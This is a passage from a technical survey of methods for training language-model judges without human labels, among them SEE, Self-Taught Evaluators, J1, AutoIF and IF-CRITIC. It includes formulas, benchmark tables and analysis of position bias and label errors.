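r = 0.7 q + 0.3 c

q = (helpfulness + correctness + coherence) / 27

c = (1 − MAE / 9)²

The quality q uses GPT-5.4's scores. The calibration c measures how well the model predicted them, where MAE is the average gap between predicted and actual scores over all five attributes. If the model doesn't give its predictions in the right format, the reward is −1.

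In one published example, the untrained model was asked about the AK-47 rifle and wrongly described it as a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It predicted scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2 for its answer, while GPT-5.4 gave the answer 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The average gap between the predicted and actual scores is 3.4, so q is 0.41, c is 0.39 and the reward would be 0.40. The trained model answered correctly and predicted its scores to within 0.8 on average, for a reward of 0.92.

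Zhang, Shan and colleagues square the calibration term c, which discourages hedging. If the true score is equally likely to be 2 or 8, always predicting 5 gives an average c of 0.44, while always predicting 2 gives 0.56. Without the square, both would give 0.67. They intended the square to put more pressure on large errors, but it rewards reducing small errors more. For a single attribute, reducing an error from 1 to 0 raises c by 0.21, while reducing it from 4 to 3 raises c by only 0.14.

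The second phase is supervised. The training program takes answers from the first phase, replaces the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores, and trains the model to predict those scores. The loss covers only the score tokens. The program selects answers from across the range of scores because middling scores would otherwise dominate.

The full procedure runs for 15 cycles on 160 questions. It requires more assessment than the number of questions suggests, since the model writes eight answers to each question in every cycle. GPT-5.4 may therefore have to assess up to 19,200 answers, which is not far below the 30,000 scored responses in Self-J.

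The table shows calibration for Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same formula as c. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Supervised phase only | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.609 |

The increase from 0.504 to 0.609 on WildBench means the average error fell from roughly 2.6 points to 2.0. SEE also did better than reinforcement learning alone, although that method used about 5,000 questions.

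On Arena-Hard and WildBench, the supervised phase alone achieved over 90% of the gain, so someone who wants only a judge may not need reinforcement learning. Used alone, that phase also lowered answer quality on WildBench from 0.560 to 0.464, even though its loss excluded the answer's tokens. The same weights produce the answers and the predictions, so training the predictions can still make the answers worse.

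Zhang, Shan and colleagues then had two other models score the answers. On WildBench, calibration rose from 0.430 to 0.564 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and from 0.524 to 0.620 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model had therefore learned more than GPT-5.4's particular way of scoring. Calibration also improved on every benchmark when they repeated the training with Llama-3-8B. However, all the judges were language models, so the tests did not measure whether the predictions agree better with human ratings.

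In SEE, GPT-5.4 supplies every training target in place of human scores, so the method is a form of distillation from a stronger model. Human labels still have an indirect role, because GPT-5.4's prompt includes human-scored responses to the same question, when available, as examples of how to use the scale.

### Elicitation or acquisition

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) distinguishes training that elicits an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. Performance before training cannot show which has happened, because a model can have an ability without showing it. Learning the required output format can also improve performance quickly early in training, which has little to do with eliciting or teaching the ability.

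The untrained model's calibration in SEE is weaker evidence of a latent ability than it appears. A model can score well on c by predicting typical scores every time, without telling good answers from bad ones. In both examples that Zhang, Shan and colleagues publish, the untrained model predicted 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, while GPT-5.4 gave both answers low marks for helpfulness and correctness. The tests with other judges do not rule out that training only taught the model to predict lower scores for hard questions, because that would improve agreement with all three judges.

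Studies of models' internal states give better support for elicitation. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict DeepSeek-V3's assessments of mathematical and scientific answers from the internal states of small models. The probes did much better than the same models did when prompted for a score, usually with fewer than 100 training examples per score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found something similar with human experts' ratings of summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemma 3's reported coherence scores agreed with the experts' at 0.50, while a probe of its internal state reached 0.68. For consistency with the source article, the probe did worse than the reported scores (0.56 against 0.64).

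Probes also learn from labels, so part of their advantage may come from learning how the raters use the scale. But a simple probe trained on few examples can't learn much about mathematics or writing, so most of the relevant information must already be in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that even training without external labels can match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks.

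Self-J's results are harder to interpret. The tested models' own ratings without a reference had an average correlation of only 11.46 with GPT-4's, while a judge trained with the plain loss reached 54.56. Ordinary training on scores therefore seems to matter much more than self-distillation. Part of the difference may come from the output format, since the untrained models wrote an explanation and a whole number, while the judge's score is an average over ten probabilities. But training on 30,000 examples can also teach a judge patterns that have little to do with judging a particular answer. GPT-4 gave the responses of Ye and Ng's own model an average of 5.32 on coding, 6.42 on everyday matters and 7.45 on academic subjects, so a judge could gain some correlation just by learning which kinds of question get low scores.

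Pretraining most likely supplies most of the knowledge needed to recognise a good answer, while training teaches the scale and the scorer's preferences. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that could help separate these contributions. It adds up the loss on each training label when the model first encounters it, then subtracts the total loss the trained model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference estimates how much reusable information the model absorbed from the training data. Neither Ye and Ng nor Zhang, Shan and colleagues report this measure for their models.

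## Training on response pairs whose better member is known in advance

Self-J starts with a response and then scores it. Another way to get labels without human annotators is to choose the label first and write responses to fit it. If one response to an instruction is a normal attempt and the other has a deliberate fault, the normal one should be better, so nobody has to compare them. Making these synthetic pairs requires only instructions, not reference answers.

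### Building the pair

In Self-Taught Evaluators, the method of Wang and colleagues, the fault is that the worse response answers a slightly different question.

1. A language model sorts instructions by category. The instructions come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues kept the 20,582 that the model classed as reasoning, because they expected these to be hard.
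2. The model answers each instruction as usual. This answer is the intended winner.
3. The model changes the instruction to one that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and writes a good answer to the new version. This answer is the intended loser.
4. A judge sees the original instruction and both answers in random order. It writes 15 judgments, each with an explanation and a verdict.
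5. A program throws out the judgments that chose the intended loser and keeps one of the others at random. If none are left, it drops the pair.
6. Wang and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the seed model, on the judgments that remain. The loss covers only the judgment, and the first and second answers win equally often.
7. The new judge repeats steps 4 to 6. Each round starts from the seed model again, so only the judgments improve from one round to the next.

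One such pair is in the training data of J1, a later judge by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025). A user asks if three objects can stand in a line with the table to the right of the bag and to the left of the box, and the bag to the right of the box. The last condition puts the box to the left of the bag, and the first puts the bag to the left of the table, so the table can't be to the left of the box. The intended winner answers that the arrangement is impossible. The intended loser answers an altered question, in which the bag is to the left of the box and the box is to the left of the table. The order bag, box, table meets every condition in that question, so the answer "possible" is right for it but wrong for the original.

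The losing answer is fluent and well organised, so a judge can't reject it on style. But it repeats the altered statements, so a judge could reject it for misquoting the user without solving the puzzle.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer. After one round of training on the resulting pairs, the judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained on altered instructions. The seed model scored 75.4, so the simpler method achieved about 63% of the gain from altered instructions.

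### What the filter lets through

Allowing fifteen attempts makes the filter in step 5 lenient. A judge that guessed at random would almost always choose the intended winner at least once. If the judge chooses the intended winner only 20% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. At 5%, the chance is 54%. The filter therefore removes mainly the pairs for which the judge almost always chooses the intended loser. It also checks only the verdict, so it can keep a judgment whose explanation is unsound.

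The repeated rounds partly protect the method against this. As the judge improves, a larger share of its judgments should be right for good reasons, so the random choice in step 5 is more likely to pick one.

### Results

RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories. The table compares the judge with two models trained on about 10,000 human annotations from HelpSteer2. One is a judge trained with the same filter and seed model, and the other is a reward model.

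| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Majority of 32 verdicts | 88.7 | 96.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 |
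| HelpSteer2 judge, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2 judge, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| HelpSteer2 reward model | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

Synthetic pairs and human labels look about equally good on this benchmark after the same number of training rounds, which is impressive given that the synthetic pairs need no annotation. Human labels led by 85.6 to 83.9 after one round, and synthetic pairs led by only 87.7 to 87.0 after four. Wang and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, 88.3 to 85.6, but it compares five rounds on synthetic pairs with one on human labels. Mixing the two sources helped little, with the best mixtures scoring 85.8 after one round.

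All the training instructions were reasoning problems, yet Reasoning improved least of the three categories that had room to improve. Chat Hard improved most, by 25 points. Many of its pairs come from LLMBar, where the worse answer is often a response to a similar but different instruction, much as in Wang and colleagues' method. This resemblance can't fully explain the gain, because training on WildChat coding pairs slightly lowered the Chat Hard score, to 55.9.

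The judge's safety score rose by 22 points without any safety pairs in its training data, and by 10 points when Wang and colleagues trained it only on school mathematics. Mathematics problems can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so the seed model probably already had this information and learned to use it when judging.

The score on the easy Chat category fell from 97.6 to 96.6, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the focus on harder instructions. The drop didn't appear in round 4. Training on the human labels lowered the score more, to 94.1.

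The gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, agreement with human preferences rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, or 79.5% with 32 votes, while GPT-4 reached 79.1%. Nearly all of this gain came in the first round. The judge improved on coding questions (from 73.8% to 81.8%) but got worse on writing (from 70.0% to 68.5%) and role-play (from 78.8% to 75.2%). This is roughly what one would expect, since the pairs train a judge to check whether an answer fits the question and contain little about which of two acceptable stories people would enjoy more. On HelpSteer2, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

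### Position bias

Random ordering during training did not remove position bias. On RewardBench, the round 5 judge was right 85.5% of the time when the better response came first and 91.1% when it came second. Across both orders, it chose the second response 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the average of the two orders. Accuracy with random orders ranged from 88.3% to 88.9%, so differences of less than 0.6 points in the table above mean little.

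A judge can also be inconsistent without favouring either position overall. On HelpSteer2, the round 5 judge was about equally accurate in both orders (71.6% and 70.3%), but it was right in both orders on only 60.6% of pairs. Subtracting 60.6% from each accuracy and adding the results shows that it changed its verdict on about 21% of pairs when the order changed. The same calculation gives 18% for the seed model, so training made the judge more accurate but no more consistent.

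Running the judge on both orders of a pair reveals these cases but doubles the compute. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) instead finds directions in the model's internal states that correspond to position and length bias, and uses them to switch the bias off. Someone could also use the same directions to make a judge more biased. The other option is to reward consistency during training, as Whitehouse and colleagues did.

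### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 17,000 use WildChat instructions, and their losing answers were written for altered versions of those instructions. The other 5,000 use MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers, and their losing answers are a model's own failed solutions. The MATH pairs therefore depend on reference answers, although no one had to compare the responses.

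The judge reasons before it gives a verdict, and it gets a reward of 1 if it picks the intended winner and 0 if it doesn't. It writes five judgments for each prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average of the five rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If two of the five judgments are right, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right judgment gets a weight of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Training then makes the right judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

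Self-Taught Evaluators trains only on judgments that reached the intended verdict, while J1 also trains on those that didn't. In J1, if all five judgments of a pair are right, or all five are wrong, every weight is zero and the pair has no effect on training. Easy pairs therefore drop out, whereas the filter in Self-Taught Evaluators would keep them and give them as much influence as hard ones.

The table shows scores before and after training. PPE Correctness tests whether a judge can pick the right one of two model answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last column averages five benchmarks.

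| Starting model | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7 → 59.2 | 69.5 → 85.7 | 48.3 → 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7 → 72.9 | 85.4 → 93.3 | 64.3 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.5 → 76.8 | 90.9 → 93.6 | 77.3 → 80.8 |

The fairest test of reinforcement learning is a comparison with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same kind of data but with fixed sets of good and bad judgments collected in advance. J1's average across five benchmarks was 5.7 points higher at 8B and 1.8 points higher at 70B, though the 70B EvalPlanner did slightly better on RewardBench (93.8 against 93.3). Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on J1's pairs, and it scored 82.6 on RewardBench. Most of the improvement from 69.5 to 85.7 therefore seems to come from the pairs, and a smaller part from the reasoning.

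J1 often solves the problem itself before evaluating the responses, in effect writing its own reference answer. In one example, the problem was to find the total of all the two-number sums that can be made from the numbers 1 to 6. J1 multiplied the sum of the numbers, 21, by 5 because each number appears in five pairs. It got 105, then found the addition error in one of the responses. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that writing a reference answer helps mainly on questions the judge can answer.

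A reward based only on the verdict does not assess the reasoning behind it. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that every token gets the same credit, including those where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. Because there are only two possible verdicts, bad reasoning often leads to the right one.

With a stricter reward, both orders of each pair go into the same training batch, and the judge earns 1 only if it is right in both. Random guessing would then succeed a quarter of the time instead of half. For the 8B judge on PPE Correctness, this reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% and lowered the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

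### A pointwise judge from pairwise labels

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses can't bias it. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one without target scores. The judge rates the two responses in separate prompts, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and receives a reward of 1 if the response meant to be better gets the higher score.

They compared the two kinds of judge on PPE Correctness, requiring a pairwise judge to pick the better response in both orders and a pointwise judge to give it a strictly higher score. The pointwise judges scored higher, even though this standard counts ties as errors rather than as undecided cases. The last two columns below instead average the two orders for pairwise judges and count a tie as half correct for pointwise ones.

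| Judge | Pairwise, strict | Pointwise, strict | Pairwise, average | Pointwise, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 61.2 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 65.2 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| J1-Qwen-32B, trained on both formats | 67.0 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 75.9 |

The two formats score about equally on the second measure, even though the pointwise judge never saw the responses side by side. Averaging 32 ratings per response raised the strict score of the pointwise 70B judge from 65.0 to 74.8, a larger gain than breaking ties at random would have produced. Taking the majority of 32 pairwise verdicts gained only 0.8 points.

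To score single responses well, a judge has to practise scoring them during training. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose between two responses, then tested it on single ones. Its average score on six yes-or-no criteria rose only from 74.5 to 75.9, while training on labelled single responses raised it to 87.9.

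Pointwise J1's scores, like a reward model's, have no fixed meaning, because rating the better response 9 and the worse one 8 earns the same reward as rating them 9 and 2. The scores also cluster between 8 and 10.

### Larger mixtures and images

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same filter to a much broader collection of data. Qwen2.5-72B writes several judgments of each case, and a program keeps those that match a known label. Some labels come from the answer keys of knowledge and mathematics tests, but the method also uses human labels from public datasets.

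Zhang, Cao and colleagues added a loss for the token that states the verdict:

loss = max( 0, 10 − log p(right verdict) + log p(wrong verdict) )

If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, the loss is still 7.8. It reaches zero only when the right verdict is about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. This loss raised the 7B judge's average over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, with about two thirds of the gain coming from one benchmark. But it probably also makes the judge nearly certain of every verdict, so the probabilities would be of little use for telling clear cases from doubtful ones.

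*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the recipe to questions about images, using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision for every step. For descriptions, the model inserts errors into one of its own answers to create the worse response. In one example, a bustling downtown with skyscrapers of 40–50 stories becomes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10–15 stories. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five attempts agree, the most common answer becomes the intended winner and a different answer becomes the loser.

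The filter is stricter than Wang and colleagues' because the judge has to pick the intended winner in both orders. At first only 19% of the data passed, but by the fourth round 43% did. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of response pairs about images, rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%) and a Llama model eight times as large (53.9%). Guessing would get 50%, so the judge matched those models as much because they judged images poorly as because the method worked. On a second benchmark, accuracy rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%.

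The safety score on that second benchmark hardly changed (31.7% to 32.9%), which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful content in their pairs. Yet Self-Taught Evaluators made large gains in safety without such content. The difference is most likely due to the seed model. A 70B text model may already be able to recognize a safe answer, while the 11B vision model may not, and training on pairs about other subjects can't teach it to.

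### When the intended label is wrong

The method assumes that the intended winner is the better response, but sometimes it isn't. One training example from Wang and colleagues asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses calculate 35% the same way, but one calls it a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge prefers the first because it uses "the more specific term", although "increase" is arguably more exact. The altered instruction was too close to the original, so its answer was just as good.

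Filtering and reinforcement learning both deal poorly with a pair whose intended loser is at least as good as the intended winner. If the judge always prefers the intended loser, the pair does no harm, because the filter drops it and J1's rewards are all zero. But if the two responses are equally good, the judge will usually pick each of them some of the time. The filter then keeps an explanation that happens to favour the intended winner, and reinforcement learning rewards it, so the judge learns to justify a preference that has no basis.

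Some errors in the labels are tolerable. Lin and colleagues found that pairs based on the most common answer produced better judges than pairs based on the known correct answer, by 8.6% and 9.5% on two groups of questions, even though the most common answer is sometimes wrong. One reason is that more of those pairs passed the filter. When they made the two training sets equally large, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

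Zangooei and colleagues use a separate model to check the labels. They start with responses already labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as containing no made-up facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second response that should have the opposite label, and DeepSeek-R1 compares the two in both orders. If the result contradicts the intended label in either order, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another response. Adding the checked pairs to the original training data raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 87.9 to 90.4, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the check. The check also relies on a stronger model's judgment, which the original recipe was meant to avoid.

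### Pairs that are too easy or too hard

An answer to a different question often has a more obvious fault than the answers people want judged. If most pairs can be settled by checking whether the response fits the instruction, training does little to teach the judge subtler distinctions. Lin and colleagues saw this problem with short answers, where changing "A" to "D" can produce an obviously wrong alternative, so they used the model's own competing answers. J1's mathematics pairs have the same advantage because the losing solutions contain real model errors.

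Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. Training on a model's right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems raised the Reasoning score on RewardBench to 83.0, compared with 81.6 for the WildChat reasoning pairs. But the WildChat pairs scored higher overall (83.5 against 79.3), so realistic mistakes in one subject did not make up for a lack of variety.

At the other extreme, the judge gets some pairs wrong on every attempt. Self-Taught Evaluators discards these pairs, which would correct the judge's most consistent mistakes. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, gradually adding harder pairs, and Lin and colleagues observed such growth. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a pair produces no training signal when every judgment is wrong. J1 makes only five attempts at a time, so it will fail to produce a correct judgment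 more often than a filter that makes fifteen, although it can try the pair again later in training.

This may be one reason the Reasoning score of Self-Taught Evaluators stayed between 81 and 84 in all five rounds. The HelpSteer2 reward model, which learns directly from labels and needs no successful judgment first, scored 90.7. The filter isn't the only reason, because the HelpSteer2 judge used the same filter and reached 86.7 in its first round.

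### What the seed model supplies

The name "Self-Taught" is only partly accurate. In the main experiment, Mixtral 8x22B, another company's model, generated all the response pairs and the first round of judgments. The judge generated its own judgments only from the second round on. When Llama-3-70B generated both the responses and the judgments in the first round, the result was 81.4 instead of 83.9. Combining Mixtral's responses with Llama's judgments gave 80.0. Self-training alone therefore improved on the seed model's 75.4 by 6 points, and using Mixtral added another 2.5.

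Wang and colleagues tested only 70B models and acknowledge that the method needs a seed model that already judges reasonably well. The later work shows that smaller models can benefit, but within limits. After training, the 8B version of J1 picked the correct answer on PPE Correctness only 59.2% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the 70B version. A weak seed model writes less reliable pairs and has fewer sound judgments to learn from. J1 avoids the first problem by taking its pairs from elsewhere.

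Wang and colleagues train the judge without human preference data, but the judge still relies on what the seed model learned from people. They assume a seed model that is already "reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences", and developers usually achieve that alignment by training on human feedback.

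## Training on constraints that can be checked one by one

A synthetic pair gives the judge a single label, which identifies the better response but not what is wrong with the other. Many instructions contain separate requirements, called constraints, such as a word limit or a tone. Checking them one by one gives several labels per response, and a program can supply some of these without using a model.

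### One instruction, three checks

Suppose a manager asks a model to write to a rejected job applicant in at most 80 words and exactly three paragraphs, with a warm tone. The model writes a friendly letter of 94 words in three paragraphs.

| Constraint | Who checks it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | A program that counts words | 0 |
| Exactly three paragraphs | A program that counts blocks of text | 1 |
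| Warm tone | A language model that reads the letter | 1 |

The score is the share of constraints met, here 2/3. With n constraints and a verdict jₖ of 0 or 1 for each, it is

score = (1/n) Σₖ jₖ

Researchers often call constraints hard if a program can check them and soft if checking them requires understanding meaning. A model can sort constraints into these two kinds. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) prompts a model to label each constraint "symbolic" or "neural", then write Python code for the symbolic ones and a question for a judge model for the neural ones.

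*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this division of labour on pairs of responses, one of which broke a constraint. When the broken constraint was hard, code picked the better response 60.6% of the time and the reasoning model QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it was soft, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Figures this far below 50% suggest that ties counted as errors. Using code for hard constraints and the model for soft ones gave 58.1% overall, against 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the model alone. The model was especially poor at checking length and keywords, which involve counting. But code alone is not enough, since about 78% of the constraints in VerIF's training data were soft.

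### AutoIF: checks that a model writes

Writing a program by hand to check every constraint would be slow. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu et al., 2025) introduces AutoIF, a method in which a language model writes the constraints, the code that checks them and the tests of that code.

1. People write a small set of seed constraints, and the model rewrites them into many new ones.
2. For each constraint, the model writes several checking functions and several test cases.
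3. A program runs every function on every test case. It keeps a function only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right. A constraint needs at least one of each to survive.
4. The model translates each function back into a written constraint. A second model compares this with the original, and AutoIF drops the constraint if they contradict each other.
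5. AutoIF attaches the constraints to real users' questions, and the model writes several responses. It also rates from 1 to 10 how well the constraint, question and response fit together, and AutoIF drops anything below 8. This removes requests such as a news article of two words.
6. Responses that pass more than half of the functions become training examples. Paired with responses that pass none, they also become preference data.

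Step 3 works by cross-validation. For example, a test case might pair the constraint "under 20 characters" with the response "Yes, I'm familiar with OET", which is too long. A function that counts words instead of characters would accept the response, failing this test and probably others. But the same model writes the functions and the tests, so a shared misreading can go undetected. If most of them ignore spaces, a function that correctly counts spaces will look faulty. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) is stricter, requiring more than 80% accuracy on six model-written tests, or at least five right. This catches more careless errors, but not a misreading shared by all six tests.

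Dong and colleagues tested AutoIF on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with checkable constraints. Qwen2-7B met every constraint on 43.6% of prompts before training and 46.6% after training on data from the larger Qwen2-72B. The result was 45.0% without cross-validation and 44.4% without any of the quality checks, so the checks account for most of the gain. Replacing Qwen2-72B with GPT-4 raised the result to 59.5%. AutoIF needs no human labels, but it benefits greatly from a strong model to write the data and code.

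AutoIF trains models to follow instructions, not to judge responses, but its functions could label data for a judge because each one checks whether a response meets its constraint. These labels would be easy to produce and mostly correct, but a judge trained only on them would mainly learn to imitate programs that already exist. The judge would be more useful if its skill carried over to constraints that no program can check, but this is doubtful. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of checkable constraints when they learn to follow instructions, and judges may do the same.

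### Labels for soft constraints

*Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He et al., 2025) produces labels for soft constraints without human annotators or a stronger judge. GPT-4o proposes five constraints for each instruction, and a model answers the instruction with one constraint, then with two, and so on. The method treats the answer written after constraint cₖ was added, oₖ, as meeting that constraint and the previous answer, oₖ₋₁, as failing it. In one example, the constraint requires a time limit in a role-play about two quarrelling friends. The answer written with the constraint has the quarrel unfold over a week, while the previous answer doesn't mention time.

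A classifier f then learns to estimate the probability that a response meets a constraint, with the loss

loss = −Σₖ [ log f(oₖ, cₖ) + log(1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ)) ]

The classifier reached 85.3% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 86.1% for one trained on manual labels. Ren and colleagues also had people rank responses to instructions with five constraints. The 7B classifier agreed with these rankings at a Kendall's tau of 0.61, the same as IF-Verifier-7B, a judge that Peng and colleagues trained on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. QwQ-32B itself reached 0.75 but took 37 seconds, compared with 0.3 for the classifier. So on this small test, training on labels derived from the instructions worked as well as training on labels from a much larger judge.

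The negative label is the weak point, because it is wrong when the earlier answer already meets the constraint. This happens often with constraints that most answers meet anyway. For example, a poem about a cat will avoid politics whether or not the instruction forbids the subject. More data would not fix this, because the same mistake recurs with every constraint of this kind.

### IF-CRITIC: one critique for the whole checklist

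*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that handles hard and soft constraints together. The judge reads an instruction, a response and a checklist of constraints, then writes an explanation and a verdict of 0 or 1 for every item in a single pass.

The training data start with 55,000 instructions from real applications and two responses to each, drawn from 15 models. The rest of the pipeline has seven steps.

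1. **Checklists.** DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, splits the instructions into constraints. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct learns from these examples to write checklists itself.
2. **Critiques.** DeepSeek-R1 writes five critiques of each response, following the checklist.
3. **Cross-model verification.** GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B check that each explanation is correct and matches its verdict. An objection from either model removes the critique of that constraint, which happened to 11.3% of the data.
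4. **Length checks.** Qwen2.5-72B finds the length constraints and copies out the relevant parts of the response. A Python script measures them, and DeepSeek-R1 revises its critique accordingly.
5. **Selection of verdicts.** The majority verdict wins, but only if at least 75% of the remaining critiques agree. If all five remain, a split of four to one passes and a split of three to two does not.
6. **Selection of explanations.** Among the explanations that support the winning verdict, a program picks the one whose wording is most similar, on average, to the others.
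7. **Training.** A second copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct learns to write the selected critiques. It then writes ten critiques of each response in a reserved part of the data, and the program looks for one with a wrong verdict. It replaces only the faulty segments with correct ones that the model wrote in other attempts, and trains the model to prefer the repaired version.

In the last step, the two critiques differ only where a verdict was wrong, so the model gets a clear signal about what to change. Choosing whole critiques by how well they agreed overall with DeepSeek-R1's gave worse results than skipping this second stage of training.

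The training targets include no human verdicts on responses, but people wrote the original instructions and labelled a small set of instructions by complexity to train a classifier for selecting them. People also inspected samples of the data and labelled three of the four test sets. Nearly everything else came from DeepSeek-R1, with help from the two checking models, at a cost of about $4,000. IF-CRITIC is therefore mainly distilled from a stronger model, with a program correcting that model's judgments about length.

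#### How accurate it is

The four test sets contain 5,335 constraints, of which the responses break 24%. In three of the sets, two annotators judged each constraint and a third person checked their work. Code judged the constraints in the fourth, Multi-IF. Wen and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of constraints flagged as broken that really are) and recall (the share of broken constraints that the judge flags). They compute F1 separately for broken and satisfied constraints and average the two, which prevents a judge that approves everything from scoring well just because most constraints are met.

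IF-CRITIC averaged 0.866 across four test sets, compared with 0.857 for Gemini-3-Pro, 0.849 for o4-mini and 0.815 for DeepSeek-R1, each with the better of two prompts. Its lead over Gemini-3-Pro depends on one test set, EvalCritic, whose checklists came from IF-CRITIC's own checklist generator. On the other three sets, Gemini-3-Pro averaged 0.871 and IF-CRITIC 0.865. IF-CRITIC has only 14 billion parameters, so matching a leading model of the time is still a strong result.

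The student also did better than its teacher, and the filters explain why. The table averages the four test sets.

| Version of IF-CRITIC | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.865 |
| No cross-model verification | 0.854 |
| No selection of explanations | 0.838 |
| No selection of verdicts | 0.829 |
| No preference training | 0.819 |
| No length checks | 0.816 |
| No filtering at all | 0.790 |

Without filtering, the student falls below DeepSeek-R1. The most valuable filter is the one that uses a program, although it covers only length.

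Wen and colleagues also compared IF-CRITIC with four models built to evaluate responses, using pairs in which one response met every constraint and the other did not. IF-CRITIC picked the right one in 88% to 98% of pairs, depending on the test set, while the best of the others reached 61% to 77%. The comparison favors IF-CRITIC because it excludes pairs that IF-CRITIC scored equally.

#### One item at a time or all together

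Judging all the constraints in one pass saves time, but findings differ on how it affects accuracy. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it checked constraints separately and 70.4% when it checked them together. In the IF-CRITIC tests, separate checks raised GPT-4.1's score only slightly, from 0.771 to 0.794, and reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better when they checked all the constraints together. IF-CRITIC's score fell to 0.837 when its training critiques covered one constraint each.

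Part of the disagreement probably arises because Pan and colleagues chose their cases in a way that favours separate checks. They kept only requirements on which four models had disagreed when checking whole lists, then took the labels for the easier cases from the same models' separate checks. Separate checks still look safer for an untrained judge that doesn't reason at length, but a judge trained on whole checklists can check a whole list at once without losing accuracy.

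### How well small models do

Using a judge to train another model against a checklist can take a huge number of verdicts, so the judge's size matters. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as judges. Its rubrics are checklists whose items can have different weights. The judges saw a question, a response and one criterion, and GPT-4o's verdicts served as the standard.

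Xie and colleagues obtained verdicts by having the model write them, by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", or by training a probe on its internal state without changing the model. The table shows average F1 on science questions.

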